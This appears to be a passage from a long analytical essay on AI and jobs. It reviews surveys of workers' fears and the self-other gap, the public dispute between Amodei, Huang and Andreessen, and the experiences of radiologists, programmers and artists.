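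The Boston Fed found the opposite pattern among workers who had come across AI in their jobs. After adjusting for income, industry, age, education and other traits, it estimated that the likelihood of fearing job loss was 6.4 per cent among those who strongly disagreed that they felt more productive since AI's introduction, 21.2 per cent among those who were neutral, and 6.1 per cent among those who strongly agreed.

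At the lower end of reported productivity gains, the surveys reached different people. Nearly half of the Boston Fed's sample strongly disagreed that AI had made them more productive. Most of these workers had not handed any tasks to AI, so they had little reason to feel helped or threatened by it, and few people like them would appear in a survey of Claude users. At the upper end, the findings do conflict. Anthropic reasons that a job's future becomes less certain when the time needed for it shrinks quickly, while the Boston Fed's researchers think the most productive users feel secure because their employers benefit from what they do.

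Either could be true of a particular worker, depending on whether customers want more of what she produces. The Boston Fed's result at the upper end is weak evidence, because only 6 per cent of the sample strongly agreed, probably fewer than eighty people, and a few different answers would change the result. Anthropic had far more respondents, but many were self-employed and had no employer to reward or dismiss them.

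### Do workers know how much of their job a machine could do?

The surveys above recorded workers' worries or expectations, but Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023), in *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, compared workers' estimates of how automatable their occupations are with an official figure. In May and June 2022, 3,012 employed Germans estimated what percentage of the core activities in their occupation machines could do. The official figure came from the Job-Futuromat, a tool run by the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. It is the share of an occupation's core tasks that experts judge a computer or a computer-controlled machine could do entirely by itself.

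Most workers (67.5 per cent) guessed too low, 21.4 per cent guessed too high, and 11.1 per cent came within five points of the official figure. The correlation between estimates and official figures was only 0.2. Workers in occupations where machines could do at least half of the core tasks gave a median estimate of 30 per cent, close to the 20 per cent given by other workers. The median official figures were 75 per cent for the first group and 25 per cent for the second. Workers in the more automatable occupations were slightly less confident in their estimates, averaging 4.3 on a seven-point scale against 4.6 for the others.

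The official figures have flaws too. They are based on the assumption that every core task takes the same amount of time, and they rate some occupations, such as administrative employee and machine cleaner, as 100 per cent automatable. Some scores are bound to be too high, and workers in those occupations will look complacent even if they judge correctly. Random errors would not explain why low guesses outnumbered high ones by three to one, but scores that were too high across the board would. The figures also describe the technology of 2019, so a translator or programmer whose guess in 2022 was above the official figure may have correctly anticipated later technology. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* gives a similar warning about exposure scores in general, which depend on every assumption about how a job divides into tasks.

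Telling people the official figure changed their views slightly. When Lergetporer and colleagues showed it to a randomly chosen group, the group's concern about their working future rose by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. In highly automatable occupations, people who did not see the figure put their chance of taking further training within two years at 37.6 per cent on average, and those who saw it put theirs 4.6 percentage points higher. Forecasts about AI in general seem to have even less effect. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a survey experiment in which Menon and Zhang showed people forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive at dates between 2026 and 2060. The earlier dates made people only slightly more worried.

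Employers' estimates matter more than workers', because employers decide whom to keep. In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) surveyed German tax advisers, who run their own firms, between November 2024 and April 2025. The advisers estimated how much of the work in four occupations machines could do, and they too guessed low compared with the Job-Futuromat's figures, which were 100 per cent for tax clerks, 80 for certified tax assistants, 62 for tax advisers and 57 for auditors. Advisers who saw these figures raised their estimates more for clerks and assistants than for auditors and their own profession. This may partly reflect reluctance to see themselves as replaceable, but the clerks' figure was also the highest and so left the most room for correction.

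After seeing the figures, the advisers did not change their short-term plans for hiring or dismissing staff, nor did their firms change their job advertisements. The advisers expected clerks to serve more clients, and firms had been short of clerks for years. A German tax clerk who told a pollster that machines could do 30 per cent of her work would have been far below the official figure, but her employer's plans would have supported her if she had added that her job was safe for now.

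### Other people's jobs

Workers often expect AI to affect other people's jobs more than their own, a tendency called the self–other gap. *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (Rainie, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) found that in December 2022, 62 per cent of American adults thought AI in the workplace would have a major impact on workers generally over the next twenty years, while 28 per cent thought it would have one on them personally. The Boston Fed found the same gap within industries. Sixty per cent of workers expected AI to bring layoffs or a smaller workforce to their own industry, while 10 per cent worried about their own job. In trade, manufacturing and transport the figures were 65 and 3 per cent.

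People are less optimistic about themselves than these numbers suggest. When Economic Innovation Group asked workers whether AI was a threat, an opportunity or neither, 42 per cent saw a threat to jobs in general and 24 per cent a threat to their own career. But nearly the same share saw an opportunity in each case, 28 per cent for jobs in general and 31 per cent for their own career. Most of the gap in perceived threat arose because more workers thought AI would make little difference to their own career. In the 2022 survey, Americans were mainly less certain about themselves. Rainie and colleagues report that 38 per cent were unsure whether AI would help or hurt them personally, compared with 22 per cent for workers generally.

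Barrera-Jimenez, Arroyo-Barriguete and colleagues (2025), in *Invulnerability bias in perceptions of artificial intelligence's future impact on employment*, also found that people distinguish their own jobs from others' more by the size of AI's effect than by whether it is good. Their 201 respondents expected AI to affect others' jobs more than their own, but only 31.8 per cent expected a more favourable effect on their own. The gap was largest in healthcare, law and public administration and smaller in technology, and it was smaller among people who knew more about AI. The team recruited volunteers through social media, so the sample does not represent any profession, and each sector had only a few dozen respondents on average.

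The ranking by profession is still suggestive. Nurses and doctors who examine patients may be right that AI will change other people's jobs more than theirs. Lawyers have weaker grounds for thinking so, because measures of exposure to AI put legal work near the top, though they could argue that courts and clients require a qualified person. Researchers are now testing whether music professionals and undergraduates also see other people's jobs as more at risk than their own, and *Other People's Problems*, an abstract for a conference in August 2026, reports preliminary support.

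The gap can exist even when nobody is mistaken, though Barrera-Jimenez and colleagues call it a bias. If AI led every industry to shed a tenth of its workers, and everyone could foresee exactly who would go, every worker would expect cuts in their industry, one in ten would expect to lose their job, and all of them would be right. The Boston Fed's figures of 60 and 10 per cent could arise in much the same way. The word "major" in the 2022 survey causes a similar problem, because a change that ruins one occupation in five has a major impact on workers generally but no impact on most of them.

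People also have good reasons to expect less risk to their own jobs than to other people's. A 63-year-old worker will be retired for most of the next twenty years. Marta, the hypothetical translator, believes her clients want a named person to answer for mistakes, and she knows them better than anyone could from a survey. She could be deceiving herself, but the size of the gap across a whole sample doesn't show whether she is. To show bias, researchers would need to ask workers to estimate the probability of losing their jobs, then count how many do. If translators on average put their own risk at 10 per cent and 30 per cent of them then lost their jobs, translators as a group were too optimistic, whatever their reasons.

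### Does using AI narrow the gap?

Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle?*, tried to learn something about the gap without knowing anyone's true risk. Ford, an economist at the Phoenix Center, a policy institute in Washington, used answers from about 5,145 employed people in the December 2022 survey. Instead of measuring how large the gap was, he asked whether it was larger or smaller among people who often used AI. In simplified notation, his equation is:

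P = a + θS + λH + δ(S × H) + controls

P is 1 if a worker expects a major impact on herself, S is 1 if she expects one on workers generally, and H is 1 if she is a heavy user of AI. Each is otherwise 0. The controls are traits such as age, income, education and industry. For a light user, expecting a major impact on workers generally raises the probability of expecting one on herself by θ, which Ford calls the translation rate. Heavy use changes the rate by δ, to θ + δ. A rate of 1 would mean that people fully applied their view of workers generally to themselves.

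Ford considers three explanations of the gap, each of which predicts a different sign for δ. The first is salience, or how easily a risk comes to mind. News reports make the danger to other workers vivid, but the danger to workers' own tasks stays abstract until they have watched the software do some of them. Heavy users should therefore apply more of their general expectation to themselves, which makes δ positive. The second is motivated reasoning, or weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants. Heavy users have seen the software's mistakes and can use them to reassure themselves that it could never do their jobs, so δ should be negative. The third is a fixed disposition to think oneself safer than others. Using AI should not change this, so δ should be zero.

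Before comparing the groups, Ford gave more weight to some light users and less to others, so that as a group they matched the heavy users on all the controls. The model then gives these probabilities of expecting a major impact on oneself:

| View of workers generally | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Does not expect a major impact | 8.6% | 8.8% |
| Expects a major impact | 48.7% | 59.1% |
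| Difference (translation rate) | 40.0 points | 50.3 points |

Light users who expect a major impact on workers generally are thus about 40 points more likely than other light users to expect one on themselves, and among heavy users the difference is about 50 points. The value of δ is 50.3 − 40.0, or 10.3 points. It is positive, as salience predicts, and chance alone would very rarely produce it. It hardly changes when the model lets every other trait affect the translation rate too. (The bulletin at one point gives the two rates as 0.49 and 0.59, but those are the probabilities in the table's second row.)

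The calculation is sound, but the label "heavy user" is misleading. Pew Research Center (2023) ran the survey two weeks after the release of ChatGPT and asked, "Just your impression, how often do you interact with artificial intelligence (AI)?" Ford counted people as heavy users if they answered "several times a day" or "almost constantly". A quiz later in the same survey treated spam filters, playlist recommendations and fitness trackers as examples of AI. Two people who used the same email service could therefore be classified differently if only one knew that its spam filter used AI. Ford describes heavy users as having seen the tools "stumble, hallucinate" and improve, but very few of them could have seen this by December 2022. He may have measured awareness of AI more than experience with it.

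How often people say they interact with AI is still a poor guide to how often they use chatbots. In February 2026, 36 per cent of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that they interacted with AI at least several times a day. In Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 16 per cent reported using chatbots that often.

Another difficulty is that Ford writes of "concern", while the survey asked about "impact". In the same survey, 16 per cent of adults thought AI would help them more than hurt them, and 15 per cent thought the reverse. Some of the heavy users who expected a major impact on themselves may have been looking forward to it. The result shows that people who report frequent contact with AI expect it to change their own work more, but not that they are more afraid.

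Heavy users may also have jobs that AI will change more. Ford replies that heavy users work in every industry, and that if exposure were the cause, they would expect more impact on themselves whatever they expected for workers generally. The table's first row shows no such difference. This reply is weaker than it looks, because people who expect no major impact on workers generally will seldom expect one on themselves, however exposed they are. Ford acknowledges that his eleven broad industry categories cannot separate salience from exposure, and that people who already see a connection between AI and their work may use it more for that reason.

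Some other patterns in his data look like good judgement. Workers aged 50 to 64 were about 10 points less likely to expect a major impact on themselves than workers under 30 who expected the same impact on workers generally, and those aged 65 or over were about 20 points less likely. This makes sense for people close to retirement. Workers in information technology were 16 points more likely than workers in hospitality to expect a major impact on themselves.

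A positive δ does not rule out motivated reasoning either, as Ford suggests. Heavy use could make the risk more vivid for some workers and give others reasons to feel safe, and δ would measure only the net effect. A fixed disposition could also play a part, which would help explain why the rate among heavy users stops at 50 points.

Later surveys find that the gap is narrower among AI users, but for different reasons. In Economic Innovation Group's survey, people who did not use AI were 18 percentage points more likely than users to see a threat to their own career and 31 points more likely to see a threat to jobs generally. The gap was 13 points smaller among users because they worried much less about other people's jobs. In Ford's data, heavy users were as likely as others to expect a major impact on workers generally, but more likely to expect one on themselves.

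Ford ends by predicting that heavy users are like the rest of the workforce, "just a bit early", and that other workers will stop feeling safe as they gain experience. His own numbers imply a much smaller change. The translation rate for all workers was about 45 points, and it would rise to about 50 if every light user became a heavy user and answered as heavy users do. Ford measures the gap as 100 points minus the translation rate, so it would shrink only from about 55 points to about 50.

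## What arguments do the fearful and the enthusiastic make about automation?

When software does part of a job, public debate offers workers about ten arguments over what this means for the whole job. Most of these arguments are older than AI. Despite their different tones, nearly all fearful and enthusiastic speakers now accept that AI will do many of the tasks in skilled work. They disagree about what will then happen to the workers.

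### From tasks to jobs

The commonest fearful argument has three premises:

- AI can do most of the tasks in a job, or soon will.
- AI costs less than a person.
- Employers will choose whichever costs less.

On this view, most people in the job will therefore lose it. According to *Behind the Curtain* (2025), an article by the American news site Axios, employers would first stop opening new positions, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally give the remaining work to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own.

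The best reply is that doing most of a job is very different from doing all of it. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, calls AI's abilities "stubbornly jagged". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath* that McCrory found no occupation in the O\*NET database in which people use Claude for every task. If AI does 90 per cent of a job in almost no time, the worker can spend all her time on the other 10 per cent and produce ten times as much. If AI takes over a share *a* of the work in this way, her output is multiplied by 1/(1 − *a*), so at 99 per cent she produces a hundred times as much.

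Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the 90 per cent argument in May 2026, but his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology* had already explained why it might not hold for long. He points out that AI companies collect the tasks their models fail at and train the next model on them. Early image generators drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many people took this for a permanent weakness. He says companies now fix most such weaknesses within months. The worker's remaining 10 per cent is therefore safe only if it is something training can't supply, such as legal responsibility for the result. The argument also holds only if there is demand for ten times as much of what the worker produces.

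### Is there a fixed amount of work?

Enthusiasts accuse the fearful of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that the economy contains a fixed amount of work, so any work machines do leaves less for people. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said in March 2026, "It’s always been wrong; it’s going to be wrong again" (Fortune, 2026). His colleague George (2026) gives farming as the main example in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy*. About a third of American workers farmed in the early twentieth century, and about 2 per cent did in 2017. Farm output nearly tripled, and the workers moved into factories, shops, offices and hospitals.

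Amodei agrees that the amount of work is not fixed. His fear rests on the speed of the change and the range of work AI can do, so pointing out the lump-of-labor fallacy does not rebut his argument. Nor does the fact that new work can appear prove the hopeful conclusion, since it may appear too late for the people who lost the old work, or in places they cannot reach.

George's account of travel agents shows how hard it is to tell how automation affects workers. American travel agencies employ about half as many people as in 2000, but the agents who remain earn 99 per cent of the average weekly wage, up from 87 per cent. George writes that the others found work elsewhere, because the share of the whole population in work, adjusted for ageing, is about the same as in 2000. That does not show where the former agents went or what they earn. The average wage in the trade may also have risen partly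 because the worst-paying agencies closed.

The economist Andrew Ure made the enthusiasts' argument in 1835 and, like the Manchester handbill of 1812, was right in the long run. But *Not the AI Revolution You Are Looking For* (2026), by the consultancy Baron Public Affairs, recalls that in 1835 the British Parliament also discussed a handloom weaver whose weekly earnings had fallen by 80 per cent.

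### A legal service at half the price

Enthusiasts also argue that cheaper services raise demand. They cite William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because efficiency made steam power cheap enough for new uses. By the same reasoning, AI lets each lawyer do more, competition lowers the price, and so many new clients come forward that firms need more lawyers. That last step happens only if demand for legal work grows by a larger percentage than the amount of work each lawyer can do.

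Suppose ten solicitors check 2,000 leases a year for tenants. Each lease takes eight hours and costs £800. If AI halves the time and the hourly rate stays at £100, the price falls to £400. The number of solicitors needed then depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If ε is the same at every price, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^ε. Each lease needs half as much labour, so employment is multiplied by 2^ε ÷ 2.

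| Response of demand | Leases checked | Hours of work | Solicitors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (ε = 0.5) | 2,828 | 11,314 | 7.1 |
| Proportional (ε = 1) | 4,000 | 16,000 | 10 |
| Strong (ε = 1.5) | 5,657 | 22,627 | 14.1 |

Employment rises if the price elasticity of demand (ε) is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Better software makes either effect larger. If AI cuts the time and the price by 90 per cent, there is work for about three solicitors if demand responds weakly to price and for 32 if it responds strongly.

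The result also depends on who keeps the savings. If the firms halve the time per lease but cut the price by only a quarter, to £600, even strong demand brings in only 3,079 leases, enough work for 7.7 solicitors. The firms' income per hour of work rises from £100 to £150, but some solicitors lose their jobs.

Demand is unlikely to respond equally strongly at every price. A tenant has one lease, and once every tenant can afford to have it checked, a lower price brings in few new customers. George concedes in a footnote that some markets have such limits, and gives the example that few households want a third car. But he thinks it absurd to suppose the world is near its limit for thinking in general. He may well be right, but a solicitor's livelihood depends on the demand for legal work, and on whether she could move to another kind of thinking if that demand ran out.

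Even if the total number of lawyers grows, some of them could still end up worse off. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the example of a large law firm whose partners gain from extra business while its first-year associates lose the document review work they were hired to do. New customers also take time to appear, and Amodei warned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies.

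### Is there anywhere left to move to?

Displaced farm workers could move to factories because, as Mokyr and colleagues noted, early machines did only a limited range of things. Amodei mainly argues that AI removes this way out because it increasingly matches human thinking in general, and so will also be good at whatever new jobs appear. Entry-level work in finance, consulting and law needs similar abilities, so graduates who could not find a job in one of these fields used to be able to try another. They would lose that option if AI affected all three at once. The economist Anton Korinek goes further, arguing that if companies build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do practically any mental work, then "labor itself becomes optional for the economy" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

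George replies that people always fail to imagine the next jobs. Most of the new jobs created since 1940 did not exist in 1940, and in 2000 it was easy to foresee unemployed travel agents but hard to foresee companies that move other firms' computing to the cloud. This is a good answer to people who expect no new jobs just because they can't name any, but not to Amodei, who accepts that there will be new tasks and expects AI to do them. The history of tractors and spreadsheets cannot settle the dispute, because those tools could not learn the new jobs.

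Amodei considers other replies. One is that firms adopt technology slowly. He agrees, and says this is why he allows one to five years for the disruption of entry-level office work, though he expects AI capable of most jobs sooner than that. Another is that people will move to physical work, but he answers that AI will speed up the development of robots. He is less sure about work in which customers want a human being. He says his sister found that Claude had a better bedside manner than the people treating her during a difficult pregnancy, but one case is little evidence of how many patients would agree.

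Economists' favourite reply is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose AI is a thousand times as fast as Marta, the hypothetical translator, at translating contracts and ten times as fast at interviewing clients. If computing power is scarce, it makes sense to use it for translation and leave the interviews to her. The principle guarantees that she can do something useful, but not that she will earn enough to live on, because no client will pay her much more than it would cost to have AI conduct the interview. Amodei adds that if the gap in productivity is large enough, the trouble of dealing with a person could outweigh what she contributes.

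The dispute therefore depends on a forecast of what AI will be able to do. Past recoveries support the enthusiasts if AI remains weak at some work that people want done, but otherwise they are little evidence that another recovery will follow.

### Beginners, dull tasks and expertise

In 2025 Aneesh Raman, an executive at LinkedIn, wrote that AI was breaking "the bottom rungs of the career ladder", as Axios reported. He had in mind junior programmers, junior paralegals and the young lawyers who learned their trade by reviewing documents. Employers hire beginners to do simple work, and beginners learn by doing it. The fear is that if AI does this work more cheaply, employers will hire fewer beginners, and in ten or fifteen years there will be too few experienced people.

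One reply is that firms will see the shortage coming and train people anyway. In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) urges employers to redesign early-career jobs around AI. But a firm that spends three years training a lawyer may lose her to a rival that spent nothing on training, so each firm has a reason to leave the training to others. George accepts that researchers at Stanford University, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas and the US Census Bureau all found entry-level jobs with high AI exposure becoming scarcer. He adds that the same researchers variously found more entry-level openings where AI assists workers or has no effect.

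The training argument also conflicts with the fear that AI will replace senior workers. If AI can do senior lawyers' work within ten years, employers will not need the seniors whom nobody trained, although the young people who never got a start will still have lost out. A shortage of experienced people would hurt clients only if AI stopped improving somewhere between the junior and senior levels, and then the high pay of the remaining seniors would give firms a reason to resume training.

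Enthusiasts describe the same simple work as drudgery. George expects automation to take over repetitive tasks and move people up to more interesting ones, and the workers Shao and colleagues surveyed did want to hand over such tasks. Whether this helps a worker depends on how much of her job consists of them. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* contrasts therapists, who could spend more time with clients if AI did their paperwork, with data entry workers, whose work is mostly repetitive. Beginners are in a similar position to the data entry workers, because they learn from the tasks that bore their seniors.

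Another popular claim is that workers will lose their jobs to people who use AI, not to AI itself. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in an interview at Stanford in April 2026 that "most people will lose their job to somebody who uses AI", and that everybody should therefore use it (Fortune, 2026). This is good advice for a worker whose colleagues are slow to learn AI, but it gives nobody an advantage once everybody follows it. It also does not determine how many jobs there will be. If demand does not grow, some workers will lose their jobs even if all of them are expert users.

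Enthusiasts also hope that AI will make expertise available to everyone. Huang argued that it was already evening things out for people who know less about technology (Fortune, 2025). A tenant who can understand her lease without a solicitor gains, but the solicitor loses part of what she was selling. Anthropic's framework describes this loss as AI "steadily compressing the value of skills that workers spent years acquiring". AI may not even things out at all, however. McCrory found that users who know a subject well succeed more often with Claude and recover better when it makes mistakes. If that remains true, AI could widen the gap between experts and everyone else.

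### Who gains, and what work is for

Some people would fear automation even if it made the economy much richer. They argue that if AI replaces labour, income moves from workers to the owners of AI companies and of firms that use AI. TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* adds that work is most people's main source of bargaining power, so a guaranteed government income would not fully replace it. Amodei similarly told Axios in 2025 that democracy depends on ordinary people having leverage through the economic value they create.

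George answers that the newly rich will spend their money and create new service industries, as they have before. This holds only if people, not AI, provide those services. A stronger reply is that governments can tax the gains. Amodei has suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3 per cent of what AI companies earn each time someone uses a model. Axios thought this might one day raise trillions of dollars, but raising one trillion in a year would require about $33 trillion of revenue, roughly the output of the whole American economy. Anthropic's framework proposes investment accounts for all Americans, which could hold shares in AI companies. According to the framework, the accounts must start before any disruption is visible, since savings need time to grow. Taxes and accounts could spread the gains, but only if voters who no longer have much economic leverage can still get governments to adopt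 them.

Some of Jacobs's respondents valued work mainly for the purpose it gave them, and no payment would satisfy people who feel that way. In a June 2026 policy essay, Amodei calls the need for meaning "ultimately more important" than the need for income. He is optimistic that it can be met, because people still devote their lives to chess and Go, and others admire them for it, although machines play better. Chess does show that people can care about doing something a machine does better. But chess players compete for the sake of the game, while much of a translator's or doctor's satisfaction comes from helping a client or patient who could not easily get help elsewhere. A hobby does not replace that, though caring for family or neighbours might.

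### One fact, two readings

In October 2026 Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. A fearful reader sees that a machine took over the central task of a skilled profession within about two years. This reader expects programmers elsewhere to be next, and beginners, who used to learn by writing code, to have nothing left to learn on. A hopeful reader sees that the engineers still work there, directing and checking the work, and that each contributes more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

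Both readers have picked out something true, but neither observation shows whether Anthropic employs more engineers than it would have without Claude, or how many beginners it hires. Even with those figures, we could not be sure what will happen at other companies. Anthropic is growing very fast and can use almost any amount of new software, so it resembles the bottom row of the table of solicitors. A firm that maintains payroll software for a fixed set of clients might be closer to the top row. The volume of code is also a poor measure of its value.

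The same person can make both the fearful and the enthusiastic argument. In his January essay, Amodei cited Anthropic engineers who had handed over nearly all their coding as evidence that AI was moving too fast for people to adapt. In May he described people for whom the remaining 10 per cent of the job expands to fill their time. The same data can also support either argument, depending on whether a writer emphasises the current level or the trend. In Anthropic's study of how people use Claude, 52 per cent of the work on its website was augmentation, which supports the headline "more evolution than apocalypse". A fearful writer could have emphasised that the share had fallen from 57 per cent a year earlier.

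### The dispute among industry leaders

The present dispute began with a forecast Amodei made in the Axios article of 28 May 2025. He said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years, but he gave no probability. He also thought it possible that cancer would be cured and the economy would grow by 10 per cent a year while a fifth of people had no job.

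Two weeks later, at a technology fair in Paris, Huang said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says (Nolan, 2025). But he accepted that some jobs would become obsolete and that everyone's job would change (TechBriefly, 2025). Anthropic replied that Amodei stood by his positions. In July 2025 Huang added that AI would cause mass job losses only if "the world runs out of ideas".

Amodei repeated his forecast in January 2026 and clarified that he had not meant AI was already displacing workers, which he thought unlikely. He wrote that the labour market might adapt as it had before, but that he would "bet pretty strongly against it". On 5 April Andreessen posted on X that the "AI job loss" narratives were "all fake" and that AI would bring a "massive jobs boom".

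On 5 May, Amodei used Jevons's argument to explain how automation could make people more productive, but warned that the speed of AI might still cause a big disruption. His January essay already contains the same argument about the 90 per cent, as a description of how earlier technologies worked, though several newspapers and magazines have treated his May remarks as a change of mind. In June he wrote that significant and lasting job loss was a "decent possibility" and might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". He denied wanting to be a "prophet of doom" and called for measures such as wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse-paid job.

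Huang has become blunter. In July 2026 he said that AI would automate many tasks and that "every single job will change", in a talk reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). *AI will not wipe out jobs* (IANS, 2026) reports that on 2 September he called the idea that all jobs will disappear "just nonsense", arguing that AI automates tasks while the purpose of a job remains. Amodei had never forecast that all jobs would disappear, so the remark does not rebut his forecast. Of the three men, only Amodei has given numbers and a deadline. Andreessen has not said how large his predicted boom will be or when it will come, so it would be hard to tell if his prediction had failed.

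The boom Andreessen predicts is also hard to reconcile with his view that AI is superior to human workers. He explained that view on a podcast in May 2026, the same week that Meta cut 8,000 jobs, according to the news site Common Dreams. AI could be better than people at many tasks and still leave them plenty to do. But the boom requires employers to hire people when demand grows, and the more generally superior AI is, the less reason they have to do so.

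All three men make money from AI. Amodei's warnings also advertise how powerful his product is, and Axios notes that Anthropic has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary to attract users and investors. But a token tax would cost his company money, as he has acknowledged. Lichtenberg suggests that the gentler tone of May 2026 could reflect new evidence, or the political risk of alarming people while Anthropic was in a lawsuit with the Pentagon. Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies, which would suffer if public fear led to strict laws. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI runs on, and in his September talk he urged every country and company to build its own AI.

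The economist Edwards, interviewed by the newsletter Platformer, takes a different position from all three. She objects to writing off American workers as unable ever to work again, and thinks those who do so underrate the workers' resilience. She also thinks the United States is badly unprepared for mass unemployment, whatever causes it, and wants the government to overhaul unemployment insurance and health care now.

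## How has the debate gone among radiologists, programmers, artists and mathematicians?

Radiologists, programmers, artists and mathematicians have had to argue about their own jobs, whereas Amodei, Huang and Andreessen were arguing about other people's. The four professions began their debates at different times, and the software they were judging varied greatly in quality.

### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that within five years software would interpret X-rays and other scans better than radiologists, though he allowed that it might take ten. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and not yet looked down.

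This was a forecast about what AI would be able to do, followed by advice that made sense only if hospitals would then need far fewer radiologists. Early results seemed to support the forecast. In 2017 a team at Stanford announced a program that beat the average of four radiologists at spotting pneumonia on chest X-rays. *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology* (Sit and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 484 students, 49 per cent of whom said AI made them less likely to consider the specialty.

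Between April and July 2019, Huisman and colleagues surveyed radiologists and trainees from 54 mostly European countries for *An international survey on AI in radiology in 1041 radiologists and radiology residents* (2021). Thirty-eight per cent feared being replaced by AI, and 48 per cent had an open and proactive attitude to it.

People with basic knowledge of AI were the most afraid of being replaced. After adjusting for other traits, Huisman and colleagues found that their odds of fearing replacement were 1.56 times those of people who knew less. Compared with that same least knowledgeable group, the odds were 0.40 times as high among people with intermediate knowledge and 0.43 times as high among those with advanced knowledge. If 40% of the least knowledgeable group were afraid, the equivalent shares would be about 51% with basic knowledge, 21% with intermediate knowledge and 22% with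 advanced knowledge.

Huisman and colleagues suggested that more training might help radiologists adopt AI. But their survey can't show that knowing more about AI makes radiologists less worried, because those who like AI are more likely to study it. Radiologists who understood the software of 2019 also had good reason not to worry, since each program could look for only one or a few things.

By 2025 the problem was a shortage of radiologists. Mousa (2025) reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year. The average radiologist earned about $520,000, 48 per cent more than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016, according to Lohr's New York Times article *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025). Hinton told Lohr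 that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, radiologists using AI found more cancers with a 44 per cent lower reading workload. Mousa gives several reasons why such savings did not lead to job losses. Programs often did worse on scans from hospitals that had not supplied their training data. Regulators and insurers were reluctant to let software work unsupervised. One study found that radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. Faster reading also led doctors to order more scans, as Jevons's argument predicts when demand responds strongly.

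If American programmes had followed Hinton's advice and stopped admitting radiology trainees in 2017, the country would have had more than 5,000 fewer radiologists by 2026. Doctors there need five years after medical school to qualify in radiology, so no new radiologists would have qualified from 2022 onwards, and programmes offer about 1,100 places a year. Hinton's dates and advice were wrong. But the staffing figures are from 2025, and AI has since become much more capable, so they are weaker evidence of how many radiologists hospitals will want in 2030.

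### Programmers

Programmers had useful AI tools earlier than most skilled workers, and they were less worried than radiologists had been. GitHub Copilot, which suggests the next lines of a program as the programmer types, appeared in June 2021. ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and could write short programs on request. Within days, Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, banned answers written with ChatGPT because too many were wrong.

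In late 2023 it was fair to say that AI could not do most programming work. Researchers had just built SWE-bench, a test of whether AI models can fix real faults in existing software projects, and the best model they tried fixed about 2 per cent. By the summer of 2025 the leading models fixed over 70 per cent of the problems in a checked and somewhat easier version of the test.

Stack Overflow's annual surveys show that many programmers adopted AI tools without trusting them. In the 2025 edition, which had about 49,000 respondents, 84 per cent used AI tools or planned to, while 46 per cent distrusted the accuracy of the output and 33 per cent trusted it. The most common complaint was about answers that were "almost right, but not quite". The share who said AI did not threaten their current job fell from 68 per cent in 2024 to 64 per cent, while the share who said it did rose from 12 to 15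 per cent. The respondents may have been more sceptical of AI than other programmers, because they still visited Stack Overflow or followed its channels when many others had switched to chatbots.

Even programmers who used AI tools daily could misjudge them. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran an experiment in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they thought it had saved 20 per cent, but the tasks had taken 19 per cent longer with it. Early in 2026 METR had to redesign the experiment, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do half of their tasks without AI.

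Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, went through the same change more publicly. In October 2025 he told interviewers that AI agents did not yet work well enough. In January 2026 he wrote that within a few weeks he had gone from writing most of his code by hand to having agents write about 80 per cent of it, and admitted that this hurt his ego a little. After that, programmers argued less about whether AI could write code and more about which parts of the job people would still do, such as deciding what to build, noticing when the code does not do what was intended, and taking responsibility for the result.

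The people in that discussion are mostly senior and may not be the ones most at risk. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records to show that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell nearly 20 per cent between its peak in late 2022 and July 2025, while older developers' employment held up. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom probably explain some of the fall. Stack Overflow's survey asks about people's current jobs, so it would miss young people who never got one.

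### Artists, writers and performers

In 2022 several companies released programs, including DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, that turn a written description into a picture. The developers had trained them on images from the web without asking the artists, and users could request a picture in a living illustrator's style by typing the illustrator's name. That December, artists filled ArtStation, a website where they show their portfolios, with protest images. In January 2023 three artists sued the companies behind Stable Diffusion and Midjourney.

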